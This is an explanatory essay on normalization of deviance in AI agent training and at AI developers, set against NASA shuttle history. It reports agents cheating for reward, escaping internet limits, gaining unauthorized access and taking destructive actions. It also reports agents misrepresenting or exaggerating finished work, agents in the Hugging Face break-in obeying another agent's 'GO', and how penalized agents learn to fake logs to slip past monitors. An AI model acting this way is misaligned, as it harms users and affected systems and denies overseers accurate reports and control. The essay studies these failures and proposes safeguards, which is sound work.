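The argument also assumes that an agent keeps its habits after training. Chen's team tested this by moving trained models to other games. Models that had learned one exploit were generally more likely to use another or quicker to find it. When the researchers trained a student model on the outputs of a cheating model, the student also cheated more.

According to Financiarul, the AI developer Anthropic trained a model on tasks with known loopholes and repeatedly rewarded it for using them. The model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations. In one cybersecurity exercise, it reportedly attacked systems outside its assignment to get the correct answers.

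That result is more worrying than cheating on a puzzle because, if it holds more widely, developers can't treat a loophole in a coding task as a problem for that task alone. But Anthropic chose tasks with loopholes and repeatedly rewarded the cheating, whereas developers normally try to close the loopholes they find. OpenAI, for example, says it has fixed the vast majority of the exploits it has observed. The experiment shows that rewarded cheating can spread, but not how far it spreads when most cheating goes unrewarded.

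None of these experiments included a disaster that happens once in a thousand attempts. In the grid puzzles, the exploit went against the designers' intentions every time. An experiment closer to the database example would give the agent a step that usually helps but very occasionally causes a disaster, and would vary how often the disaster happens. Researchers could do this at little expense with practice databases.

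### Reckless actions in Anthropic's models

Anthropic's own measurements are the main evidence that training doesn't simply make agents more reckless. In April 2026, it published the *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it shared only with selected partners. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. To see how the model behaved in training, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand attempts and used an earlier model to summarize them and flag anything worrying. It also monitored the model's use inside the company and ran dedicated tests.

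| Behavior of Mythos Preview | Setting | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around limits on internet access | Training | About 0.05% of attempts |
| Succeeding in this | Training | About 0.01% of attempts |
| Gaining extra access on the machine when blocked | Training | About 0.2% of attempts |
| Trying to get around restrictions | Use inside Anthropic, including earlier versions | Under 0.01% of responses |
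| Taking a destructive action | Simulated test | 0.3% of cases |

In every training case Anthropic saw, the model used its internet access only to complete the task. But downloading data that gave away the answer was cheating for reward, and getting online to do it crossed a boundary. The rates were low, but 100,000 attempts would still include about 50 tries at getting online, ten of them successful, and about 200 cases of gaining extra access. Because the rates combine much of the training process, they can't show whether the behavior was becoming more common, as it did in OpenAI's run.

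The simulated test is the most direct evidence on whether models accept a risk of disaster. Anthropic gave each model a difficult, partly finished task under time pressure, with nobody to ask for help. Another language model simulated the results of its commands, so no real system was at risk. The easiest way forward was to do something destructive that nobody had authorized. Mythos Preview did so in 0.3 percent of cases and gave up too readily in another 0.5 percent. Anthropic reports that both rates were lower than those of any earlier model it had tested.

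In a second test, researchers took real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and restarted each session just before that action. Mythos Preview was less likely than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, to take a destructive action next. The size of the difference depended heavily on which sessions the researchers used.

A model that rarely misbehaves can still pose a high risk. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far, but also the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misbehavior. People gave it harder tasks and watched it less closely, and it was better at getting around obstacles. Anthropic compares it to an experienced mountain guide who is more careful than a novice but leads clients on much more dangerous climbs.

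Anthropic also counted a few dozen significant incidents during its own use of the model, nearly all with earlier versions. In one, a researcher asked an agent to stop a single evaluation job, and it shut down similar jobs for every user despite specific warnings to be careful. This goes beyond cheating or crossing a boundary, because the agent ignored a known danger and did real damage. Anthropic says the long sessions on networked computers in which such incidents happen are hard to imitate in automated tests, so the 0.3 percent figure may not apply to these incidents.

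### What training changed

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. This further training, called post-training, includes reinforcement learning. To see what post-training had changed, Anthropic collected records of trained versions of the model misbehaving and cut each one off just before the misbehavior. It then had both the original text-predicting model and the final model continue each record.

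The final model was more likely to cheat on tasks and do more than its instructions allowed. It was slightly less likely to deceive or take destructive actions. Because Anthropic chose moments when a trained model had misbehaved, the comparison probably makes post-training look worse than it was. This makes the drop in destructive actions more credible and the rise in cheating somewhat less credible.

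The result partly fits the argument. Cheating and overstepping can help an agent pass, so outcome-based training could strengthen them. Destroying files usually doesn't help, and Anthropic had also adjusted its training several times to discourage reckless behavior. But post-training includes much more than rewards for outcomes, so the comparison can't isolate their effect. Anthropic did trace some aggressive behavior to training data that had reinforced very similar actions.

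Anthropic also linked patterns of activity inside the model to concepts. While the model took forbidden actions, patterns linked to rule-breaking, security risk and concealment were often active, even when its written reasoning mentioned none of these. In one session where the model was searching for login details it wasn't allowed to use, it was more likely to stop and refuse when researchers strongly amplified a pattern linked to unsafe code. Earlier versions of the model were less likely to act destructively if they wrote out their reasoning first.

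This differs from normalization of deviance. NASA's engineers had come to see the damage as acceptable, so they no longer thought of it as a violation. In these sessions, something in the model still distinguished the forbidden action from an ordinary one, but the model took it anyway. Such patterns are hard to interpret, and an active pattern doesn't prove that the model understood the danger as a person would. It does suggest that training can make an agent break a rule without removing what the agent has learned about it.

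Newer models have not been consistently more careful. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, reported that the model occasionally took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. It did so somewhat more often than Claude Opus 4.8, another recent model, and its overall behavior was slightly worse than Mythos Preview's.

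The newer model sometimes reasoned about how a grader might score its work, but almost never said so openly. Anthropic found that this reasoning became more common during training, especially in environments with graders the model could exploit. It was less common in settings that resembled ordinary use.

### Misbehavior in everyday use

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thinks system cards give too favorable a picture. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he describes agents that exaggerate what they have done, play down problems and claim to have finished tasks when they skipped part of them. On very difficult projects that ran for a long time unsupervised, he often saw them cheat without making this clear. His experience was mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which came before the Mythos models.

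When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, it often left out substantial parts without mentioning it. If he then asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted at once that it hadn't. The other agents he used to review the work sometimes accepted misleading summaries, even when he had told them to look for the kind of cheating that had taken place. An agent that cheated and exaggerated could look more successful than one that had made more progress.

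Greenblatt suspects the main cause is poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. If a grader can't tell that part of a task is missing, an agent may score better by leaving out a difficult part than by attempting it and visibly failing. This is a mild, everyday form of cheating for reward. He saw agents cross boundaries much less often, for instance by using login details they shouldn't have. He doesn't think the agents were deliberately sabotaging his work or pursuing a hidden goal.

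Greenblatt acknowledges that he uses agents in unusual ways, on long and difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. He thinks this explains part of the gap between his experience and what he expected from the system cards. He also suspects that Anthropic relies too much on its own tests and internal use, and that commercial pressure may play a part. His observations are compatible with the 0.3 percent figure, which measures destructive actions by a later model, because a model that rarely takes destructive actions can still often misrepresent its work. He gave about a 70 percent chance that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year.

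A larger collection of complaints suggests that other users have had similar trouble. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, taken from public posts and sorted by a language model. About 43 percent involve agents doing more than users wanted, 17 percent involve destructive actions, 7 percent unauthorized access and 6 percent reward hacking. A report can fall into several categories. The site's classifier rated 121 reports (3.4 percent) as severe, meaning the harm was critical or irreversible.

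Nobody has verified these reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted project than about an exaggerated summary. There is also no record of how many tasks agents completed without trouble, so the numbers can't show how often any of this happens. They are even less useful for counting risks that caused no harm, because a user whose agent skipped a backup but still repaired the database would have no reason to complain.

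## Whether AI developers are drifting in the same way

A company that trains agents has standards it can relax, although training itself has none. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are prone to the same drift as NASA, even if all their employees mean well, because a company can complete all its safety procedures and still come to accept more danger. They name four causes: production pressure, false assurance from earlier success, structural secrecy and weak independent oversight. The first three closely match the causes Vaughan found at NASA.

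### The evidence for each cause

Barkett and colleagues cite competition among a handful of developers and the rivalry between the United States and China as sources of production pressure. They conclude that people who want to delay a release now have to prove that it is dangerous, as Thiokol's engineers had to. They rely mostly on theoretical work about technology races and on government strategy papers. These sources show that the pressure exists, but not that it changed any particular release.

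Barkett and colleagues see false assurance in the way developers treat good test results and earlier trouble-free releases as evidence that the next model is safe. Each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter rules. Inferring safety from this record would be poor reasoning, because the next model is usually more capable than the last. Safe shuttle launches in warm weather were similarly weak evidence that a launch in cold weather would be safe. But Barkett and colleagues mainly cite research on the limits of tests. They don't identify a decision in which a developer approved a model because the previous one had caused no trouble.

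As evidence of structural secrecy, Barkett and colleagues cite several safety researchers who left AI companies and said publicly that products were taking priority over safety. But a researcher who resigns in protest may have fully informed the leadership and been overruled, which is a different problem from warnings not reaching the leadership. Barkett and colleagues add that some of those who left describe standards eroding as successive releases passed without visible trouble. These accounts could be the most direct evidence of normalization at an AI company, but the paper leaves a systematic study of them to future work.

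They compare the oversight of AI developers with that of Boeing, whose 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019. In both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of faulty sensor data. During development, Boeing had given this software more power and made it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, whose managers overruled some of their own engineers. AI developers likewise write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have passed.

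The comparison accurately describes who checks whom. But the aviation regulator had gradually handed over work it was supposed to supervise, whereas AI developers have never had a strong regulator. Weak oversight makes drift harder to catch, but it isn't evidence that drift has occurred.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their historical cases can't show how often drift ends in failure, and they say they have no "smoking gun" for AI. We would also expect resignations and revised safety policies at companies that are learning as they go. Barkett and colleagues suggest a partial test: a company that is learning should change its policies after new safety findings, while one that is normalizing deviance should change them after moves by its competitors.

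That test can help separate learning from competitive pressure, but it doesn't isolate normalization. A company that lowers a standard because a rival is catching up may know exactly what it is giving up. Lowering a standard is normalization only if past success is the reason, so why a company did it matters as well as when.

### Trust in unreliable output

The security researcher Johann Rehberger makes a narrower claim that is closer to Vaughan's idea. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his argument that companies are coming to treat the output of language models as reliable when it isn't. A model may ignore its instructions, and an attacker can exploit this by hiding new ones in a web page or email that the model reads, which is called prompt injection. A careful company would check what a model proposes before letting it do anything important. Rehberger says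 companies increasingly skip the check because "it worked last time," and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Willison wonders whether anyone will care until prompt injection causes serious economic harm.

Rehberger describes a standard, a departure from it, and past success as the reason for accepting the departure. Past success is even weaker evidence here than it was for the shuttle, because the risk depends partly on attackers' motives, which had no bearing on whether an O-ring failed. Attackers may ignore a product until it handles something worth stealing, so a year without a successful attack may only show that nobody has tried very hard.

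The Hugging Face break-in supports the premise that models are unreliable in this way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but held back, reasoning that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorization and went ahead, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

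It is harder to show that companies relaxed their safeguards because nothing had gone wrong. That would take evidence of which companies dropped human checks and why, and Rehberger's claim is a general observation. Removing a human check also doesn't always lower the standard of safety. OpenAI offers customers a system in which a second model reviews risky commands, then blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on attempts from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But the reviewer is also a language model, and a company that trusted it only because it hadn't failed yet would be making the mistake Rehberger describes.

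### What OpenAI knew before the break-in

According to OpenAI's reports, agents improvised a message board on a server that supplied software packages. OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble several times before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems on July 11.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | No response described |
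| June 27 | An alert, which they traced to agents using the board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Signs of a takeover of the package server, after an outage | Took the server offline, blocked known routes and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | No new alert reported | Restarted the cybersecurity tests |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the tests |

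Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were back on the internet. Later that day they set up a new message board on the rebuilt server.

This record shows clear signs of structural secrecy. The staff who responded on June 27 knew that agents were using a message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know, or at least did not know how important it was. Arnold Aldrich also did not know about the waived O-ring constraint before Challenger's last launch.

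The July 5 repair also resembles the way NASA closed foam anomalies after replacing damaged tiles. OpenAI fixed the flaw that agents had used to take control of the server and then resumed testing, but the agents were still inclined to look for flaws and soon found others. OpenAI says it did not yet understand the wider implications of the agents' behavior.

Whether this was normalization depends mainly on why the test continued on June 27, when people at OpenAI knew that the agents had broken its limits. By then agents had been leaving each other messages for more than six weeks without any harm that OpenAI had noticed. If the on-call staff let the test run for that reason, they had begun to treat a violation as normal. But OpenAI's reports don't explain why the staff let it run. They may have thought that scanning a network was unremarkable in a hacking test, or underestimated how far the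 agents could get. NASA's engineers left years of documents explaining why they accepted damaged O-rings, but there is no comparable record of OpenAI deciding that this behavior was acceptable.

OpenAI isn't entirely consistent about how serious the lapse was. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," while its summary, published the same day, says "should have."

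### Ordinary neglect of security

Many security specialists see a simpler failure. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) gives that reading in its title. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. An essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology says cybersecurity practitioners have largely blamed AI companies for not taking basic precautions.

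OpenAI's account gives them good grounds. Many test environments shared one set of credentials for the package server by design, and the agents needed only those credentials to build their first message board. OpenAI also used monitors to read its models' written reasoning in many large training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

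A company can't relax a precaution it never took, so neglect of this kind isn't necessarily normalization, though the two can overlap. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers have no mature standard to measure themselves against, but cybersecurity has long had standards, such as giving each program only the access it needs. If OpenAI's staff omitted such precautions because earlier tests had gone well without them, past success would have weakened those standards.

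OpenAI gives other reasons. Some tasks required software packages or web pages, and the company says its controls reflected what it understood about the threat at the time. It also deliberately left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the models' full capabilities. These reasons are plausible, but they don't explain why the tests continued after June 27.

The essay in AI as Normal Technology falls between the two camps. Its authors agree that known methods would have prevented the break-in, but they don't think controlling more capable agents is a solved problem. They also admit they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

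### Why Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 is easier to classify because the company published its reasons. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't adopt adequate safeguards before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

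Version 3.0 removed that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues mainly that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

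In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- It couldn't tell clearly when a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had acted slowly, and American policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.
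- The safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible."

According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that its decision to lower the written standard reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. It did not cite a lack of harm from earlier models as a reason, or claim that experience had shown the old standard to be too strict. It made the change openly, while still describing the danger that the standard was meant to prevent.

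Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels of safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. That would have been closer to what NASA officials did when they decided that a cracked turbine blade no longer counted as a failure. Anthropic gave up the promise instead of redefining it. Critics may reasonably reply that the public lost the same protection either way.

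In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The account concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise.

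By the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, this revision counts mostly toward normalization, because competition was a main reason for it. But the distinctive feature of normalization is that people stop seeing the departure as dangerous, and that is missing here. We can't tell from the published reasons whether past success also played an unstated part, but it may have, since a company that had suffered a catastrophe would have found the pledge much harder to drop.

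Later revisions may provide better evidence. Anthropic issued five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between September 2023 and February 2026, and the changelog of a later edition (2026) lists four more between April and July. The number of revisions doesn't show whether the rules became looser or stricter. Finding out would require comparing the wording of each version and checking what happened shortly before it, as Barkett and colleagues recommend.

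### Pauses before and after harm

Both companies have also stopped work at considerable cost, and an organization that had fully accepted the risk would have little reason to do that. By July 25, OpenAI had shut down all training and use of the research model behind most of the break-in. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to safety and security work. On August 26, it was still holding back its largest planned training run. Axios reported that OpenAI was also delaying the release of its Astra model.

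These pauses came after agents had broken into another company, and organizations tend to react to failures they can't overlook. The pauses show that OpenAI could respond to visible harm, but we can't infer from them how it would have treated another month of violations that caused none.

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is more relevant. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. If that is accurate, OpenAI acted on a warning before the public release could do harm. But the company was under close scrutiny at the time, so this decision doesn't show what it would do after a long quiet period.

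The companies' published reports are also evidence against structural secrecy. On July 21, a day after making the connection, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in. It later let two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how its models had behaved. But Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16 and was already tracing it, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long. Publishing a full account afterwards also doesn't mean that information reached the right people before the break-in.

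Anthropic provides the best evidence against drift, because it acted on warnings months before it reported, in July 2026, that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. In February, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to satisfy a reward for honesty. Nobody had been harmed, and the company could have kept the progress and watched for worse signs.

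In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that ran them. The company flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or flaws that allowed cheating, and put them back only after fixing them. That month it also began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

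The same account describes weaknesses that a drifting organization might also have. By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It had relied largely on a single layer of defense in its cybersecurity tests. The July incidents happened because an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had mostly reviewed samples of test records afterwards instead of watching the tests as they ran.

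Anthropic's staff had also dismissed some warnings from automated monitors as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. This is the closest parallel in the company's account to NASA's habit of calling foam strikes "in-family." Anthropic doesn't say whether reviewers dismissed the warnings because similar ones had led to no problems, which would be normalizing a known kind of defect, or because they had too many to examine properly, which would make workload and the pace of production the cause. It is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

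## Ways to give a violation a cost before it fails

People who dismiss a warning or waive a limit usually save time and face no penalty until something fails. An AI agent that takes a shortcut in training may even get a higher reward for it. Remedies for both problems involve judging the act, or the safety margin it used up, regardless of the result. Every violation then brings a penalty, not just the one in dozens of flights or a thousand attempts that ends in failure.

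### Measuring from the original standard

Limits loosen because people compare each anomaly with the worst one they have already accepted. Comparing each one with the original standard instead would show the full departure. Reviewers treated the erosion on flight 61-A as familiar because an earlier flight had come back with worse. The design allowed no erosion, so a report that used the design as its standard would have listed a violation. Flight 61-A was at least the tenth flight to have one.

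People can still change a standard under this rule, but they have to do it openly and for some reason other than the last flight's safe return. Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI developers treat earlier releases as "precedent rather than proof" and produce new safety evidence for each more capable model. They also recommend that developers investigate odd behavior instead of treating it as part of a risk they have already accepted.

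A developer can only measure deviations from a standard it has written down. On October 16, 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or testing advanced AI agents. The agencies were NIST, which develops technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies ask operators to define each agent's security boundary and permitted scope of action.

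The agencies also define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's limits on its task or on human oversight. The definition doesn't require harm, so an agent that breaks out of a test without doing damage has still caused an incident.

Nobody seems to have tested this measure on its own. NASA had strict written standards for the booster joint and the foam, but they didn't prevent the drift, because the managers who needed the shuttle to fly could also decide how to classify the damage.

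### Taking waivers away from the people with the schedule

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly, and have sole power to grant waivers. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Such an authority would have prevented Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project before the Challenger accident, from waiving the launch constraint on his own boosters, as he did six times.

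NASA had tried something similar before. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission asked for a safety office with direct authority across the agency, independent of the programs it checked. NASA created the office, and its head reported to the administrator. But the Columbia board found that the office mostly set policy, while safety staff working on the shuttle still depended on the shuttle program for money. They lacked the means to do their own detailed analyses, so they had to either accept the program's analysis or argue against people who knew more than they did. The office still existed, but budget cuts and NASA's way of funding safety work had greatly weakened it.

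One of the board's models was SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, which began after the USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat since 1915, about one every three years. It has not lost a submarine certified under SUBSAFE. At the old rate it would have lost around 20, so the risk has clearly fallen. But submarines and crew training also changed over those decades, and there was no comparison group, so no one can say how much of the improvement came from independent certification.

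NASA's record after Columbia is mixed. In July 2005, on the first flight after the accident, a large piece of foam broke off a different ramp on the tank and missed the orbiter. NASA stopped flying for almost a year and removed the ramp. In 2002, by contrast, it had flown again within two months of a foam strike that dented a booster. Before the next flight, in 2006, the chief engineer and Bryan O'Connor, still the head of safety, recommended against launching because other pieces of foam could come loose. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the heat shield was damaged. The shuttle returned safely, but one safe flight is weak evidence about whether he was right. Still, the objection reached Griffin intact, and he had to take personal responsibility for the risk.

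Barkett and colleagues want AI companies to have safety groups that can halt a release and that managers under pressure to ship cannot override. They would also require companies to answer every formal safety objection in writing and provide a way for objections to reach someone outside that chain of management. At OpenAI, an internal safety group assesses safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, which is a weaker power than sole control over waivers. A board committee oversees the group's work. OpenAI says it will now specify who can pause work after an agent misbehaves and who can approve a restart.

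### Reporting near misses without blame

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and close calls to NASA, whose analysts remove the names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though accidents and crimes don't qualify. Reporting a near miss therefore benefits the person who does it, even though nothing went wrong, and the report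 bypasses any manager who might prefer not to pass it on.

People have sent ASRS well over a million reports, and it has alerted airlines and airports to many specific hazards. This shows that people will report when they feel safe doing so, but not how many accidents the system has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may mean more danger or more willingness to report. The earlier study of US airlines found that they improved only after near misses whose danger was obvious, so when the danger is less obvious, someone has to explain why the event was nearly a disaster.

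For AI agents, the US agencies define a "control near-miss" as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. They ask developers to share such cases voluntarily with NIST and the NSA. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a standard record covering the agent's assignment and tools, what the agent did beyond them, how people detected and stopped it, and the conditions under which work resumed.

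The essay gives an example from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorized real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Investigators found no resulting harm, so these violations, in about one run in 12, would appear in a record of acts but not in a record of outcomes. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary products.

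Companies also have reasons to stay silent that an individual pilot doesn't have. The National Law Review article that summarizes the guidance also advises companies to consider having a lawyer direct incident investigations, to preserve their legal protections. That is sensible for the company, but it could keep useful details from everyone else.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the guidance is aimed mainly at organizations that train and test agents. About half of the roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. The definition of a control incident also excludes agents that follow an attacker's hidden instructions, because the agencies count those actions as instructed. His company has a commercial interest in the problem,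 but a developer that counted only control incidents would miss the unsafe trust in model output that Rehberger describes.

### Making the case for going ahead

The engineers who raised concerns before both shuttle accidents would have prevailed if managers had needed to prove that it was safe to go ahead. Under the US guidance, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organizations should start or resume training runs and tests only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.)

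Leaders can be satisfied too easily, as NASA's were. The guidance includes a more demanding practice, which is to show before restarting that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's actions against them. Managers then need a result from the repaired system, not just an assurance that it has been fixed.

OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind. When its monitors send one of their most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. Under such a rule, the June 27 alert about the agents' message board would have been a reason to pause if it had counted as severe enough.

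Pausing for every alert will waste a lot of time if false alarms are common. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 contains a serious violation, and a monitor catches 90 percent of violations but also flags 1 percent of harmless attempts. In 100,000 attempts, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, about 11 false alarms for each real one. Staff will mostly be stopping harmless work, and after a few weeks they may assume that the next alert is false too. Anthropic is trying to make its automated reviews more precise and harder to dismiss, and a strict pause rule probably needs both improvements.

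There is no record yet of how often OpenAI has used its rule or what the rule has prevented. The US practices were also issued without results from a trial. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they draw on established cybersecurity methods and on NIST's experience of testing advanced models.

### Grading the shortcut itself

In training, the most direct remedy is for the grader to penalize the shortcut whether or not it causes harm. In the group of eight attempts at the database repair, all four agents that skipped the backup passed, and only two of the four careful ones did. Graded on the result, the shortcuts each had an advantage of +0.58, and the careful attempts averaged −0.58. If the grader fails every attempt without a working backup, only the two careful successes pass. They get +1.73 each, and the other six attempts get −0.58 each.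 The careful attempts now average +0.58, so training on the same eight attempts favors making a backup, even though no database was lost.

A check that catches one shortcut in five also penalizes shortcuts far more often than a penalty for disasters, which applies to about one shortcut in 1,000. Because penalties are more frequent, the size of each one matters less, which helps when a training method limits the effect of any single bad score.

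Developers can instead reward the sound step. A bonus of 0.15 for a working backup would raise the careful route's average score from 0.80 to 0.95, above the shortcut's 0.90. But the grader must give the bonus only once. Otherwise, an agent could make seven backups, skip the repair and score 1.05. Anthropic had a similar problem when its model exploited a reward for honesty by adding disclaimers.

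All of this depends on what the grader can detect. Suppose an agent can skip the backup openly or fake a log entry to hide the omission. The grader fails half of the open shortcuts but only 5 percent of the hidden ones. The open shortcut's pass rate falls from 90 to 45 percent, but the hidden one still passes 85.5 percent of the time, more often than the careful route, so training will favor hiding. If the agent switches from open shortcuts in 10 percent of attempts to hidden ones in 60 percent, flags per 1,000 attempts fall from 50 to 30, and a developer who watched only the flags would think the problem was shrinking.

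In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2026) warns that models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks developers can't yet rely on any of the proposed fixes.

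The risk is greatest when the monitor reads the model's written reasoning, because a model could escape the penalty by changing what it writes. Anthropic therefore tries not to train on that reasoning. In spring 2026, it found that it had accidentally trained on it in a fraction of its runs, and it added technical safeguards against a repeat.

Developers can avoid teaching evasion by keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward. For example, they could discard the attempts it flags, so that those shortcuts get no reward but also no penalty. The shortcuts that the monitor misses still pass more often than careful attempts, so training still favors them, though less strongly. Developers can also train against one monitor and keep another only for measurement, which at least lets them notice when the first monitor's flags have become unreliable.

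### Repairing tasks that have no honest solution

When an agent can't complete a task within the rules, only a violation can pass, so a penalty has to counter the strongest incentive to break them. It is better to fix or remove the task. Anthropic says tasks that are vulnerable to cheating, or impossible without it, contribute disproportionately to misbehavior. It now asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle before they run it.

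OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty training tasks, but its runs are so large, and their software so prone to small failures, that it can't easily ensure every task works as intended. An unsolved task may also be difficult rather than faulty, so if OpenAI removed all 198 hacking tasks that no model had solved, it might lose the ones that would best measure a stronger model.

Graders could give some credit to an agent that reports that it is stuck. If a pass earned 1 and an honest report earned 0.2, an agent with a 1 percent chance of cheating successfully would do far better to report. The same credit would also give it an incentive to give up on any solvable task where its chance of passing was below 20 percent. Giving the credit only on tasks the developer knows to be impossible would reduce that incentive, but the developer would have to deliberately include some impossible tasks in training,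 where the right answer is to stop.

The wording of a task can create problems too. Anthropic advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." Both sentences describe the same limit, but the second becomes false if someone misconfigures the network. In the incidents Anthropic reported in July, models were told they were offline when they were online, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they reached were real.

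### Making rare failures common

Airlines train pilots for engine failures in simulators because most pilots will meet few or none in real flights. Agent developers could similarly rig some practice tasks so that the repair always destroys the database. On these tasks, a careful agent would restore its backup and still pass 80 percent of the time, while one that skipped the backup would always fail. If a share m of all tasks is rigged, the shortcut's overall pass rate is about 0.90 × (1 − m), which drops below 0.80 once m is more than one in nine. The careful route then scores higher without any special penalty for disasters, because they are about 110 times as common as in real work.

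The agent must not be able to recognize the rigged tasks, or it may learn to make backups only in those tasks. It could also become too cautious and back up data that nobody needs. To reduce that risk, developers can include rare failures more often but give each one less weight. If they rig one task in ten and give each resulting disaster a hundredth of its usual weight, disasters keep their natural share of the average reward.

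Designers then have to penalize disasters again, but the penalty works much more reliably. Without rigged tasks, most runs of 500 shortcut attempts contain no disaster to penalize, but with one task in ten rigged, 500 attempts would include about 50 disasters. Neither version helps with a failure that the designers haven't imagined, since they can't rig a task to produce it.

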